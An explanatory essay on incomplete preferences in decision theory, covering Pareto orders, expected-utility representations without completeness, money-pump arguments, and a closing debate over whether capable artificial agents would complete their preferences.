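The first and last add up to 3, so at least one of them is 1.5 or more, and the middle plan loses under any weights.

Other ways of combining the two scores do rank the middle plan first. If the company adds their square roots, the outer plans get about 1.73 each and the middle one gets 2. This total also preserves every strict preference in the Pareto order, because raising either score raises the sum. Taking square roots changes how far apart the scores are, but not which plan is faster or safer. So whether a weighted sum can select an undominated plan depends on the scale of the scores, which an ordering does not determine.

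Banerjee and Pattanaik's result covers all completions, but weighted sums produce only some. If the company believes that a point of speed is always worth the same amount of safety, it can reject (1, 1) without knowing the amount, because one of the extreme plans scores higher at every exchange rate. But if it thinks the first point of safety matters more than the third, it may want (1, 1), which no weighted sum of the original scores will rank first.

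The company can also add some comparisons without settling on an exact weight. Suppose it decides that a point of safety is worth $k$ points of speed, where $k$ is at least 1 and at most 2. Then A = (3, 1) is worth $3+k$ and B = (1, 3) is worth $1+3k$. B is worth more than A unless $k$ is exactly 1, when they tie, so the company can now choose B over A. A plan scoring (4, 1) remains incomparable with B, since it is better if $k$ is below 1.5 and worse if $k$ is above 1.5. If that plan is available, the company can try to narrow the range further, but otherwise it has no need to.

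### The best of each comparable group

One can also leave the missing comparisons unfilled and optimise within groups of comparable options. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *Connected Incomplete Preferences*, define a maximal domain as a chain, or group of mutually comparable options, such that no option outside it is comparable with every member. Suppose the company has A = (3, 1), A− = (2, 1), B = (1, 3) and a poor plan C = (1, 1). The maximal domains are {A, A−, C} and {B, C}. C belongs to both because A, A− and B all beat it, but neither contains both A and B.

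Gorno (2017) used this decomposition in *The structure of incomplete preferences* to connect choice under incomplete preferences with maximising local utility functions. Within each group the preference is a total preorder, so ordinary maximisation works there, at least when a utility function exists. An option is undominated in the feasible set exactly when it is best in one of the set's maximal groups.

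Every option belongs to some maximal group, and an undominated option is best in any group that contains it, so every undominated option is best in some maximal group. Conversely, suppose $x$ is best in a maximal group but some feasible $y$ beats it. Then $y$ is at least as good as everything in the group, so it is comparable with every member. Since the group is maximal, it must already contain $y$, which contradicts the assumption that $x$ is best in it. A− is best in the smaller group {A−, C}, but that group is not maximal because A can be added to it.

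Each of the plans (0, 3), (1, 1) and (3, 0) is a group by itself, so this method keeps the middle plan, which weighted sums miss. But it gives the company no way to decide which group to choose from. Adding comparisons merges groups, until only one remains under a complete preference. Gorno shows that larger groups correspond to more decisive preferences.

### Decisiveness and invented precision

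Many missing comparisons can be left unfilled. The company does not need to compare two dominated plans with each other. Elizabeth Anderson argued that some comparisons have no point, and she called the project of ranking every work of art by aesthetic value foolish and boring. Chang replied that people do sometimes have to compare such goods. A museum that can afford only one of two paintings has to choose between them, but it can still leave the rest of its collection unranked.

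Assuming completeness saves a lot of work when a model has to cover many choices. Gorno and Rivello quote John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who conceded that a person may not always be able to say which of two alternatives she prefers. Without completeness, they wrote, utility would have many dimensions, which they found "more complicated and less satisfactory". This is a reason to assume completeness for convenience, but it gives little evidence about whether people's preferences are complete.

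Filling in missing comparisons is convenient, but a completion adopted for one decision also settles comparisons that the decision didn't require. Suppose the company chooses B over A by giving each point of speed a weight of 1 and each point of safety a weight of 1.1. These weights imply that 11 points of speed are worth exactly 10 points of safety. Any safety weight above 1 would have led to the same choice, so the choice gives no reason to favour 1.1 in particular. A manager who finds the figure a year later may still use it to decide whether a new safety measure is worth the delay.

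Filling gaps with ties can lead to wrong predictions about what people will buy, even though it seems more modest. Gorno and Rivello describe a shopper who sometimes spends all her money on one good and sometimes on another when their prices are equal. An economist who assumes complete preferences has to conclude that she is indifferent between the two bundles. If the price of the second good then rises by half, she can afford less of it, so the economist predicts that she will no longer spend everything on it. But if she cannot compare the bundles, she might well still sometimes spend everything on the second good. This is the small-improvement argument with a loss in place of the improvement.

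Some experimental evidence suggests that forcing people to answer does not produce a settled preference. Abul Naga and Papi report a 2016 experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people chose less consistently when they had to choose. Incomplete preferences could explain a substantial share of their decisions. In a 2017 experiment designed to distinguish indifference from indecision, Qiu and Ong found strong evidence of indecision. These results suggest that an analyst should not treat every forced answer as a preference the person already had.

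Still, someone may have good reason to fill in a missing comparison even if there was no answer to discover. In Chang's view, when the reasons we are given leave two options on a par, we can commit ourselves to one of them and thereby create a reason to stick with it. The person who commits to music then has a reason to turn down the legal career next year, and she doesn't have to claim that music was better all along. Such commitments also help a chooser avoid a series of choices that her missing comparisons permit but that could leave her worse off. If the company commits to B, it should record that it chose B this way, so that nobody later mistakes the decision for a finding about what safety is worth.

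## Is an ordering of outcomes enough when actions have uncertain results?

So far, the delivery company has known what each plan would score. Suppose it is now unsure, and cares about a single outcome that can take the values 1, 2 or 3, where higher is better. These values are totally ordered, with no ties or missing comparisons. One plan leads to 2 for certain, and another gives an even chance of 1 or 3. The company can't infer from the ordering alone whether the chance of 3 is worth the risk of 1.

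A plan with an uncertain result is a lottery $p$, which gives each outcome $x$ a probability $p(x)$. The standard way to compare lotteries is by expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

$$E_p(u) = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x).$$

If outcome 1 has a utility of 0 and outcome 3 has a utility of 1, the utility of outcome 2 can be any number $t$ strictly between 0 and 1. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 and the sure plan has $t$, so the sure plan is better if $t$ is 0.7 and the gamble is better if $t$ is 0.3. Both utility functions represent the same ordering of outcomes. The company can therefore have a complete preference over outcomes and still be unable to compare two actions.

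### What the ordering alone supports

Some lotteries are easy to compare whatever $t$ is. For example, an even chance of 2 or 3 is better than both of the plans above. The general rule is first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every outcome $x$, it gives at least as high a probability of getting $x$ or better, and a higher probability for at least one $x$.

To see why every utility function that respects the ordering agrees with this rule, list the outcomes from worst to best as $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and write the expected utility as a sum of steps:

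$$E_p(u) = u(x_1) + \sum_{k=2}^{m} \big[u(x_k) - u(x_{k-1})\big]\, P_p(x_k \text{ or better}).$$

Every bracket is positive, so raising any of the probabilities raises the sum. Conversely, if $p$ has a lower chance than $q$ of reaching some $x_k$ or better, a utility function that rises steeply at $x_k$ and hardly at all elsewhere ranks $q$ above $p$. So if two lotteries differ and neither dominates the other, some utility functions favour the first and others the second.

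Stochastic dominance is a Pareto order in which the scores are these probabilities. With three outcomes, each lottery's scores are its chance of yielding at least 2 and its chance of yielding 3. The sure plan gets (1, 0), the gamble gets (0.5, 0.5), and the even chance of 2 or 3 gets (1, 0.5), which beats both. A total order on $m$ outcomes thus gives the company an $(m-1)$-criterion Pareto order on its lotteries.

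### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

A chooser needs preferences over lotteries themselves to rank them all. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what conditions these preferences must meet for her to maximise expected utility. A common modern version of their result has four axioms. Here $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)r$ is a lottery that gives $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $r$ otherwise.

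- **Completeness:** she can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.
- **Independence:** for any $r$ and any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, $p \succsim q$ exactly when $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)r \succsim \alpha q + (1-\alpha)r$.
- **Continuity:** if $p$ beats $q$ and $q$ beats $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ beats $q$, and $q$ beats some other mixture of them.

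Her preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that $p \succsim q$ exactly when $E_p(u) \ge E_q(u)$.

The three outcomes show how the axioms produce the missing number $t$. The chooser compares 2 for certain with gambles that give 3 with probability $a$ and 1 otherwise. Independence implies that a higher $a$ makes a better gamble. Completeness lets her compare each gamble with the sure 2, so there is a threshold below which she prefers 2 and above which she prefers the gamble. Continuity ensures that she is indifferent at the threshold, which is $t$. Independence then lets her replace outcome 2 in any lottery with the gamble she finds equally good. The result is a lottery between 1 and 3 in which the chance of 3 is $p(3) + t\,p(2)$. This chance is the expected utility of the original lottery, and transitivity lets her rank the original lotteries by it.

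Without completeness, there may be a range of gambles that she cannot compare with the sure 2, rather than a single threshold. Without independence, she could judge lotteries by their worst outcome. She would then prefer 2 to 1, but be indifferent between them once a coin flip might give her 1 anyway. Without continuity, she could minimise the chance of 1 and consider the chance of 3 only to break ties. She would then prefer 2 to any gamble that might give her 1, and no value of $t$ below 1 would represent that preference.

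The resulting utilities contain more information than utilities that represent only an ordering of outcomes. One can change their zero point and unit, but any other change alters the ranking of some lotteries.

Independence is plausible because a lottery never delivers both of its prizes. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) point out in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that few people would satisfy it if the mixtures were of coffee, milk and sugar. How much someone likes milk in such a mixture depends on what else is in the cup.

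### Dropping completeness

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory for people who cannot compare every pair of lotteries. He called completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", in a passage quoted by McCarthy and colleagues. So he objected both that real people violate completeness and that a rational person might.

Aumann looked for a single utility function $u$ that agrees with the comparisons the chooser does make:

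$$p \succ q \text{ implies } E_p(u) > E_q(u), \qquad p \sim q \text{ implies } E_p(u) = E_q(u),$$

where $\succ$ is strict preference and $\sim$ is a tie. As with the safe scores for delivery plans, a lottery that maximises $E_p(u)$ over the feasible set is therefore undominated. The function also gives a completion that satisfies independence, which most ways of completing a preference over lotteries would not.

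Suppose each gamble gives either 3 or 1. The company prefers 2 for certain when the chance of 3 is at most 40%, prefers the gamble when the chance is at least 70%, and cannot compare the two when the chance is in between. Any $t$ strictly between 0.4 and 0.7 then gives a utility function of Aumann's kind. With $t = 0.6$, the company would choose the sure plan over the even gamble, and with $t = 0.45$ it would choose the gamble. Both options are undominated, but an observer who knew only one of these functions could not tell which comparisons the company had made and which came only from the function.

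In a correction under the same title as the original paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

### A utility for every way of settling the question

To record exactly which comparisons someone has made, one can use a set of utilities. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave conditions in 2004 under which a preference over lotteries has a set $U$ of utility functions such that

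$$p \succsim q \quad \text{exactly when} \quad E_p(u) \ge E_q(u) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

The company's preference corresponds to the utility functions with $t$ from 0.4 to 0.7. Expected utility changes linearly with $t$, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. The even gamble is better than the sure plan at $t = 0.4$ and worse at $t = 0.7$, so the two are incomparable. If $U$ contains only one function, the preference is ordinary expected utility. If $U$ contains every function that respects the ordering of outcomes, the preference is stochastic dominance. A chooser who has made only some judgements about risk falls between these two cases.

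The outcomes themselves can also be incomparable if the functions in $U$ rank them differently. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets such a preference as unanimity among several complete preferences, and notes that in some economic examples the decision-maker actually consists of several agents.

When there are finitely many outcomes, a preorder on lotteries has such a set of utilities if it satisfies independence and one form of continuity. McCarthy and colleagues use a form that Aumann introduced. It requires that if $y$ mixed with $x$ is better than $z$ however small the share of $x$, then $y$ is at least as good as $z$. They show that the two conditions are also enough for countably many outcomes, but that with uncountably many, some preorders satisfy both and have no such set of utilities. They recover the result by also limiting how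 many different orders of magnitude the gaps in value can have.

### Finding every undominated lottery

Aumann's method finds one undominated lottery, but an economist who wants to predict what an undecided person might choose needs all of them. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) showed when maximising one utility at a time finds them all. Under Evren's rule, $p$ beats $q$ only if $p$ has strictly higher expected utility for every utility in $U$, and they tie only if their expected utilities are equal for every utility in $U$. Evren also requires $U$ to be compact and takes it to be convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members.

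Suppose the feasible set of lotteries is also convex, so that the chooser can choose any mixture of the lotteries in it. Then a feasible lottery is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some $u$ in $U$.

A lottery that maximises some $u$ is undominated because no other lottery is better under that $u$. For the converse, suppose that $U$ consists of two utilities $u$ and $v$ and their weighted averages, and plot each feasible lottery at the point $(E(u), E(v))$. These points form a convex region because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. If $p$ is undominated, no point of the region lies both above and to the right of it, so a straight line through $p$ separates the region from everything above and to the right of $p$. The slope of the line determines weights for $u$ and $v$, and $p$ maximises the weighted average.

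Without convexity there may be no such line. In Evren's example, Klaus has to book a restaurant for a guest and doesn't know whether the guest prefers vegetarian food or meat. One restaurant specialises in vegetarian dishes, another specialises in meat, and a third serves both at lower quality. The table shows one set of utilities that fits the example.

| Choice | If the guest prefers vegetarian food | If the guest prefers meat |
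|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian restaurant | 1 | 0 |
| Meat restaurant | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed restaurant | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin flip between the specialists | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No restaurant beats another under both utilities, so all three are undominated. But like the middle delivery plan that weighted sums missed, the mixed restaurant maximises no weighted average of the utilities, because one of the specialists scores at least 0.5 whatever the weights. If Klaus can also flip a coin between the specialists and stick to the result, that choice beats the mixed restaurant under both utilities, so maximising weighted averages no longer misses an undominated option. Evren discusses Yuval Heller's proposal that people should choose only options that no mixture of the available options beats. On that view, Klaus should never book the mixed restaurant.

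Evren's rule differs from that of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok because theirs can fail in two ways when one maximises a single utility. Take stochastic dominance on the three outcomes, represented by every $t$ from 0 to 1 inclusive. At $t = 0$, outcomes 1 and 2 have the same utility. If the feasible lotteries are 1, 2 and all mixtures of them, every one of them maximises this utility, though only 2 for certain is undominated. We could leave out $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, which would still represent the same preference, but the set of utilities would then no longer be compact and could miss undominated lotteries. Suppose the feasible lotteries form a disc when we plot the chance of at least 2 against the chance of 3. The lottery with the highest chance of at least 2 is undominated, but it maximises expected utility only at $t = 1$. (Evren notes that, by Aumann's results, this second failure cannot occur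 when the feasible set has flat sides and finitely many corners.)

His stricter rule avoids both problems, but it gives up some comparisons that seem reasonable. With $t$ from 0.4 to 0.7, the sure plan is better than a 40% chance of 3 for every value of $t$ except 0.4, where they tie. Under Evren's rule, that one tie makes them incomparable. In exchange, the rule makes it possible to find undominated lotteries one utility at a time. He thinks this trade-off is reasonable in a tool for analysis, but concedes that it is a disadvantage in an account of how people ought to choose.

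### Preferring a gamble to an option that none of its prizes beats

Klaus prefers the coin flip to the mixed restaurant, although he prefers neither specialist to the mixed restaurant. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, argues that such preferences are suspect. Under his axiom of Negative Dominance, one lottery is preferred to another only if some possible outcome of the first is preferred to some possible outcome of the second. If preferences are complete, violating the axiom means preferring a lottery whose best outcome is no better than the worst outcome of the alternative.

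In Lederman's example, a consumer would like to gain one apple and one orange. She cannot compare her current holdings with gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or with losing two apples and gaining four oranges. An even chance of these two trades gives her, on average, one more apple and one more orange. If she values gambles by their average results, she prefers this gamble to her current holdings, even though she prefers neither of the possible trades to them.

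Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich range of outcomes. Preferences represented by a set of expected utilities always satisfy independence, so his argument challenges this whole way of representing incomplete preferences. He constructs a consistent alternative that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence.

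The strength of the objection may depend on why the comparison is missing. Klaus can defend his coin flip by pointing out that the guest has a definite taste, and that the flip has a higher expected utility whatever that taste is. The consumer has no such defence if there is no correct exchange rate between apples and oranges for her to discover.

Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied a stronger axiom. Under their axiom, if $p$ is incomparable with $q$, and $p'$ with $q'$, then a mixture of $p$ and $p'$ is incomparable with the same mixture of $q$ and $q'$. This is too strong, because, as Lederman notes, it can conflict with stochastic dominance. The delivery company's plans show how. Let B− = (1, 2) be a less safe version of B. A is incomparable with B−, and B is incomparable with A−, so the axiom makes an even chance of A or B incomparable with an even chance of A− or B−. Yet if the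 company used one coin for both lotteries, the first would give A instead of A− on heads, and B instead of B− on tails. Negative Dominance allows the company to prefer the first lottery, since A is better than A−.

### Reducing a lottery to one value

The company can also compare lotteries by reducing each to a single value, and some rules for doing this need no utilities. If it judges lotteries by their worst outcome, it prefers 2 for certain to the even gamble, and if it judges them by their best outcome, it prefers the gamble. Either rule turns a total order on outcomes into a total preorder on lotteries. But the choice between the rules expresses an attitude to risk, which the ordering of outcomes doesn't provide.

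Jansson and colleagues ask which rules, or measures, are safe to optimise. They consider two conditions, stated here for outcomes where higher is better:

- **M1:** if some of the possible outcomes improve and none gets worse, the measure does not fall.
- **M2:** if every possible outcome of one lottery is better than every possible outcome of another, the first has a strictly higher measure.

M1 is too weak, though it sounds natural. A measure that gives every lottery the value 42 satisfies it, and so does one that only counts the possible outcomes. Someone who maximises a constant measure can choose a lottery whose outcomes are all worse than every outcome of another lottery. M2 rules this out, and it also excludes measures that depend only on the spread of results. Suppose one plan costs between 1.1 and 1.2, and another costs between 0 and 1. A company that minimises the width of the range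 picks the first plan, although the second is certain to be cheaper.

Jansson and colleagues conjecture, based on automated tests, that M2 is necessary and sufficient for never choosing a lottery that another beats in this sense. This can be proved briefly if the measure's values are totally ordered and any two lotteries can form the feasible set. If M2 holds, a lottery that beats another has a higher measure, so no feasible lottery beats one that maximises the measure. If M2 fails for some pair, the worse lottery's measure is at least as high as the better one's, so someone choosing between only those two may choose the worse.

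M2 is still a modest requirement because it applies only when the ranges of outcomes do not overlap, so a measure can satisfy it and yet conflict with stochastic dominance. If the company judges by the worst case, it is indifferent between a 50% and a 10% chance of 3 when the outcome is otherwise 1. Judging by the most likely outcome is even less reliable. A lottery that gives 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 has 3 as its most likely outcome. If the company improves the lottery by replacing the 1 with a 2, the most likely outcome falls to 2.

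| Measure | Satisfies M2? | Can it select a stochastically dominated lottery? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with better outcomes given higher utility | yes | no |
| Worst or best outcome | yes | yes, when measures tie |
| Most likely outcome | yes | yes, even without a tie |
| Narrowness of the range | no | yes |

The choice among measures that satisfy M2 can matter as much as getting the facts right. Jansson and colleagues give a stylised example in which a government weighs the cost of cutting emissions now against uncertain damage from climate change later. Judging the damage by its best case gives a different set of undominated policies from judging it by its worst case. They conclude that people who accept the same evidence can rationally support contradictory policies because their attitudes to risk differ.

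### Using a few comparisons of differences

A chooser who cannot give exact utilities may still know more than how she ranks the outcomes. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022), in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, let her rank some differences between outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. Suppose the company judges that the step from 1 to 2 matters more than the step from 2 to 3. Then $t > 1 - t$, so $t$ is above 0.5 and the sure plan is better than the even gamble. This one judgement settles a comparison that the ordering left open, and the company does not need to know the exact value of $t$.

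Their method also allows for imprecise probabilities. One action is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function and every probability distribution that fit the available information. Suppose the company knows only that the gamble's chance of 3 is between 40% and 60%. If that chance is 60% and $t$ is 0.55, the gamble is better, while at 40% it is worse, so the two plans are incomparable again. (Preferences can also tie probabilities and utilities together. *The shape of incomplete preferences* represents some incomplete preferences by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function that may depend on the state of the world.)

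To recover more comparisons, Jansen and colleagues introduce a threshold $\delta$. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, every strict preference between outcomes must correspond to a utility difference of at least $\delta$. When one step matters more than another, their sizes must also differ by at least $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.2$, the company's judgements require

$$t \ge 0.2, \qquad 1 - t \ge 0.2, \qquad t - (1-t) \ge 0.2,$$

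so $t$ is between 0.6 and 0.8. The sure plan is now at least as good as the gamble even if the chance of 3 is 60%, and it is better if the chance is lower.

If there are finitely many outcomes and states of the world, a computer can check this by linear programming, a method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. For each extreme probability distribution, it finds the smallest advantage in expected utility that the first action can have over the second. The first action is at least as good if none of these minima is negative. Here the minima are 0.2 when the chance of 3 is 40% and 0 when it is 60%.

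Jansen and colleagues apply the method to choices with several targets, where the chooser may have meaningful numbers for some and only rankings for others. They show that it can compare more actions than the Pareto order can. Raising $\delta$ never enlarges the set of undominated actions, and it may produce an action that is at least as good as all the others. But these gains come from excluding utility functions, so the company needs a reason to think that its smallest meaningful difference is as large as the $\delta$ it chooses. In this example, no utility function meets all the conditions if $\delta$ is above one third.

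## Do undominated choices at each step add up to an undominated plan?

So far, the delivery company has made one choice from one feasible set. But decisions often come in a sequence, and a chooser's early choices determine which options she has later. If her preferences are incomplete, she can make a series of choices that each seem acceptable and end up with something worse than she could have had.

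### From A to A− in two steps

Take the three plans A = (3, 1), A− = (2, 1) and B = (1, 3) again, ranked by the Pareto order. The company is running plan A and knows in advance that it faces up to two decisions:

1. It can keep A, which ends the matter, or give A up.
2. If it gives A up, it chooses between B and A−.

At the second step, B and A− are incomparable, so the company may take either. At the first step, giving up A could lead to B, which is not worse than A, so giving it up seems acceptable too. But if the company gives up A and then takes A−, it ends up with a plan that is slower than A and no safer.

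This cannot happen to a company that has a total preorder and works backwards from the end. At each final step it predicts that it would take a best option, and at each earlier step it takes a branch with the best predicted result. That result is at least as good as the predicted result of any other branch, and each branch's predicted result is at least as good as anything else in the branch. By transitivity, nothing the company could have reached is better. For example, if A and B tie, then B is better than A−, so the company would never take A− at the second step.

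In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses trees like this one to argue that rationality requires complete preferences. A money-pump argument tries to show that people whose preferences break some rule would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew the whole situation in advance. Here the company gives up a point of speed instead of money. In Gustafsson's terms, A− is a "souring" of A, since it is worse in one respect and the same in all others. The tree works because A− is still not worse than B, the same pattern that the small-improvement argument relies on.

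Gustafsson grants that this tree is a poor way to exploit anyone. The company's preferences allow it to take A−, but they also allow it to take B, and then the would-be exploiter has only swapped one plan for another. To show that incomplete preferences force a loss, Gustafsson needs a tree in which the company's preferences allow no choices that avoid one.

### A tree in which caution backfires

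Gustafsson first argues that giving up A is a mistake whatever the company does next. Suppose it gives up A and takes A−. If its preferences are rational, one of its two choices must have been irrational. The second was not, because A was no longer available and the company does not prefer B to A−, so the first must have been. But Gustafsson says that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the chooser actually does later. Giving up A is therefore irrational even if the company goes on to take B.

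This supports a cautious rule that the company should not pass up an option if it might later take a worse version of it and could not get anything better than the original. A company that follows this rule keeps A in the two-step tree, but Gustafsson builds a longer tree in which the same rule works against the company. Let A−− = (1.5, 1) be a slower version of A−, and B− = (1, 2) a less safe version of B.

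| Step | The company can take | Or it can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | go on to step 2 |
| 2 | A−− | go on to step 3 |
| 3 | B | go on to step 4 |
| 4 | B− | take A |

The argument works backwards from step 4, where A and B− are incomparable, so the company might take either. At step 3, going on might therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything better than B, so caution requires the company to take B. At step 2, it is in effect choosing between A−− and B, which are incomparable, so it might take either. At step 1, going on might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not lead to anything better than A−, so caution requires the company to take A− immediately, even though it could have had A by going on at every step.

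The argument relies on several principles, and its critics mostly reject one that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. According to this principle, the rational choice at a step depends only on the options one can still reach from there. So once the company has given up A, A should not affect its choice between B and A−.

But suppose the company has a firm habit of never taking anything worse than an option it has passed up. It then knows that if it gives up A, it will take B. Since it does not prefer A to B, giving up A seems as harmless as choosing B directly. Gustafsson's argument still implies that giving up A is irrational, because the argument does not depend on what the company expects itself to do. He acknowledges that this may seem puzzling, but replies that the habit would block the argument only if breaking it at the second step were irrational, which Separability rules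 out.

He also thinks completeness is less demanding than it sounds, because having a preference between two options means being disposed to rank them in a certain way if one compared them. Someone can therefore have complete preferences without comparing every pair, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. The company has no such disposition for A and B, so it would still count as irrational.

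### Avoiding the loss without completing the preference

One reply is that the company should compare whole plans instead of single steps. In the two-step tree, it can keep A, swap A for B, or swap A for A−. The last plan is dominated, so the company should choose one of the other two.

The company also has to carry the plan out. If it gives up A intending to take B, but then considers only the options that remain, it may take A− after all, because A− is undominated among them. It must therefore remember its plan and use it to choose between options that its preferences leave open. This is a modest demand here, because B is no worse than A−. Someone with cyclic preferences might have to carry out a plan by taking an option she likes less at the time. One participant in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online discussion, is willing to do this with pizza toppings.

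Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, credits the two-step tree to Ruth Chang and proposes that one should never take an option worse than one already turned down. Under this rule, a company that had turned down A would have to take B.

If strict preference is transitive, the company can follow this rule without acting against any of its preferences. Suppose it moved to a later step because at least one result there, $y$, was not worse than anything it had turned down. With finitely many options left, either $y$ is undominated among them or some undominated option $z$ beats it. Nothing the company turned down can beat $z$, because by transitivity it would also beat $y$. The company can therefore always choose an option that no remaining or rejected option beats.

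Following the rule takes more memory than sticking to a plan. The company can forget a rejected option once it has rejected a better one, but it has to keep track of the others. With many criteria, it may have to remember most of what it has turned down. The rule also makes choices depend on history. Two companies with the same preferences, both facing B and A−, may choose differently because one previously turned down A. An observer who didn't know this might conclude that the company that turned down A prefers B to A−.

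Another limitation of the rule, taken literally, is that it depends only on past choices. Suppose the company can take A− now, or wait and choose between A and B. If it expects to choose B, it is in effect choosing between A− and B, and it has not yet turned anything down. The rule therefore allows it to take A−, even though it could have had A.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) combines this rule with the comparison of whole plans. At each step, the agent considers the acceptable plans among those still available and picks one that no other acceptable plan beat earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never ends up with a result that another available plan would have improved on, provided that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. Under uncertainty, this holds for an agent that makes a new plan at each step, as long as the probability of an event does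 not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that uses backward induction does not need this condition on probabilities.

The simplest reply is to keep what one has unless offered something strictly better. The economist Michael Mandler defended this habit, known as status quo maintenance, in 2005. A company that holds A refuses to swap it for B, and one that holds B refuses to swap it for A−. Such a company needs to remember only what it holds now. Every swap it makes is an improvement, so by transitivity it never ends up with something worse than it started with.

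But the outcome then depends on where the company starts. It keeps whichever of A and B it has first, even when both are on offer. It can also miss improvements. Suppose it holds A−, can swap A− for B, and can then swap B for A. It refuses the first swap because B is not better than A−, so it never reaches A. A company that compared whole plans would make both swaps.

### Do capable agents complete their preferences?

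People who try to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave have argued about the same decision trees. Some appeal to what they call coherence theorems, which supposedly show that an agent either maximises expected utility or pursues a strategy that another available strategy dominates. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would not pursue a dominated strategy, so it would maximise expected utility.

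Thornley reviewed the theorems cited to show that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, and found that none of them shows it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that certain beliefs lead people to accept bets they are sure to lose, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments come closest, but they rest on debatable principles such as Separability, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. Even if rationality requires completeness, it doesn't follow that the agents people build will have complete preferences.

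In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth considered an agent that keeps its anchovy pizza when offered mushroom and keeps its mushroom pizza when offered anchovy. No utility function describes its preferences, but it does not seem to lose anything by having them. Wentworth suggested modelling such agents as committees of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto over trades. He later changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), where he and Lorell argue that such a committee does lose something, and that its members can do better by agreeing to complete its preferences.

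In their example, David and John share a pizza. David's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 1, 2 and 3, and John's are 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy is therefore incomparable with the other two, just as B is with A and A−.

To see what they lose through the vetoes, suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and then receive one offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni.

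| What they agree | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |
| Only John gives up his veto | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| Only David gives up his veto | 25% | 25% | 50% | 2 | 2.25 |

If both give up their vetoes, the chance of anchovy stays the same and pepperoni replaces mushroom, so both are better off. But if pepperoni offers were three times as common as anchovy offers, giving up both vetoes would make anchovy rarer and leave David worse off. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise the contract. David could give up his veto with probability one third, which would restore the chance of anchovy to 50%.

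Once David and John have both given up their vetoes, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar contract helps whenever an agent ranks two options but can't compare either with a third. If no options form this pattern, missing comparisons behave like ties and a utility function represents the preference. They conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. They present the argument as a sketch and list some weaknesses, including its assumptions that David and John agree about which offers are likely and that they look ahead when signing the contract but not when trading.

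The contract improves on the vetoes, but the vetoes are a form of status quo maintenance, which was already known to miss improvements. An agent that compared whole plans would never choose the plan in the first row of the table, because the plan in the second row is better. It might choose any of the other three, since none of them is better than another.

Wentworth and Lorell still have a point, because each of the other three rows matches what an agent with some total order of the toppings would do. The second row follows the compromise, the third follows David's order, and the fourth follows John's. If David and John can randomise over agreements, the available lotteries form a convex set, and by the result that Evren used, every undominated lottery maximises some weighted average of their utilities. So in a situation like this one, an agent that picks an undominated plan and sticks to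 it acts as if it had complete preferences.

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth raised a similar objection to Petersen's rule, suggesting that the agent completes its preferences all at once when it picks its plan at the start. Petersen replied that picking a plan does not create a preference for it. A company that is offered A, A− and B might take B today and A tomorrow, which it would not do if it had come to prefer B. Petersen also asked for an example of a commitment that the agent would prefer over following the rule, since the proofs exclude any change of plan that would predictably leave it better off.

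Petersen grants that some completion can happen when an agent does not know what choices lie ahead. If the company has given up A for B and someone unexpectedly offers it A−, it must refuse under the rule, so it acts as though it preferred B to A−. But Petersen proves that completion happens only if new options appear, and that even then some sets of options always remain on which the agent never completes its preferences.

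### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

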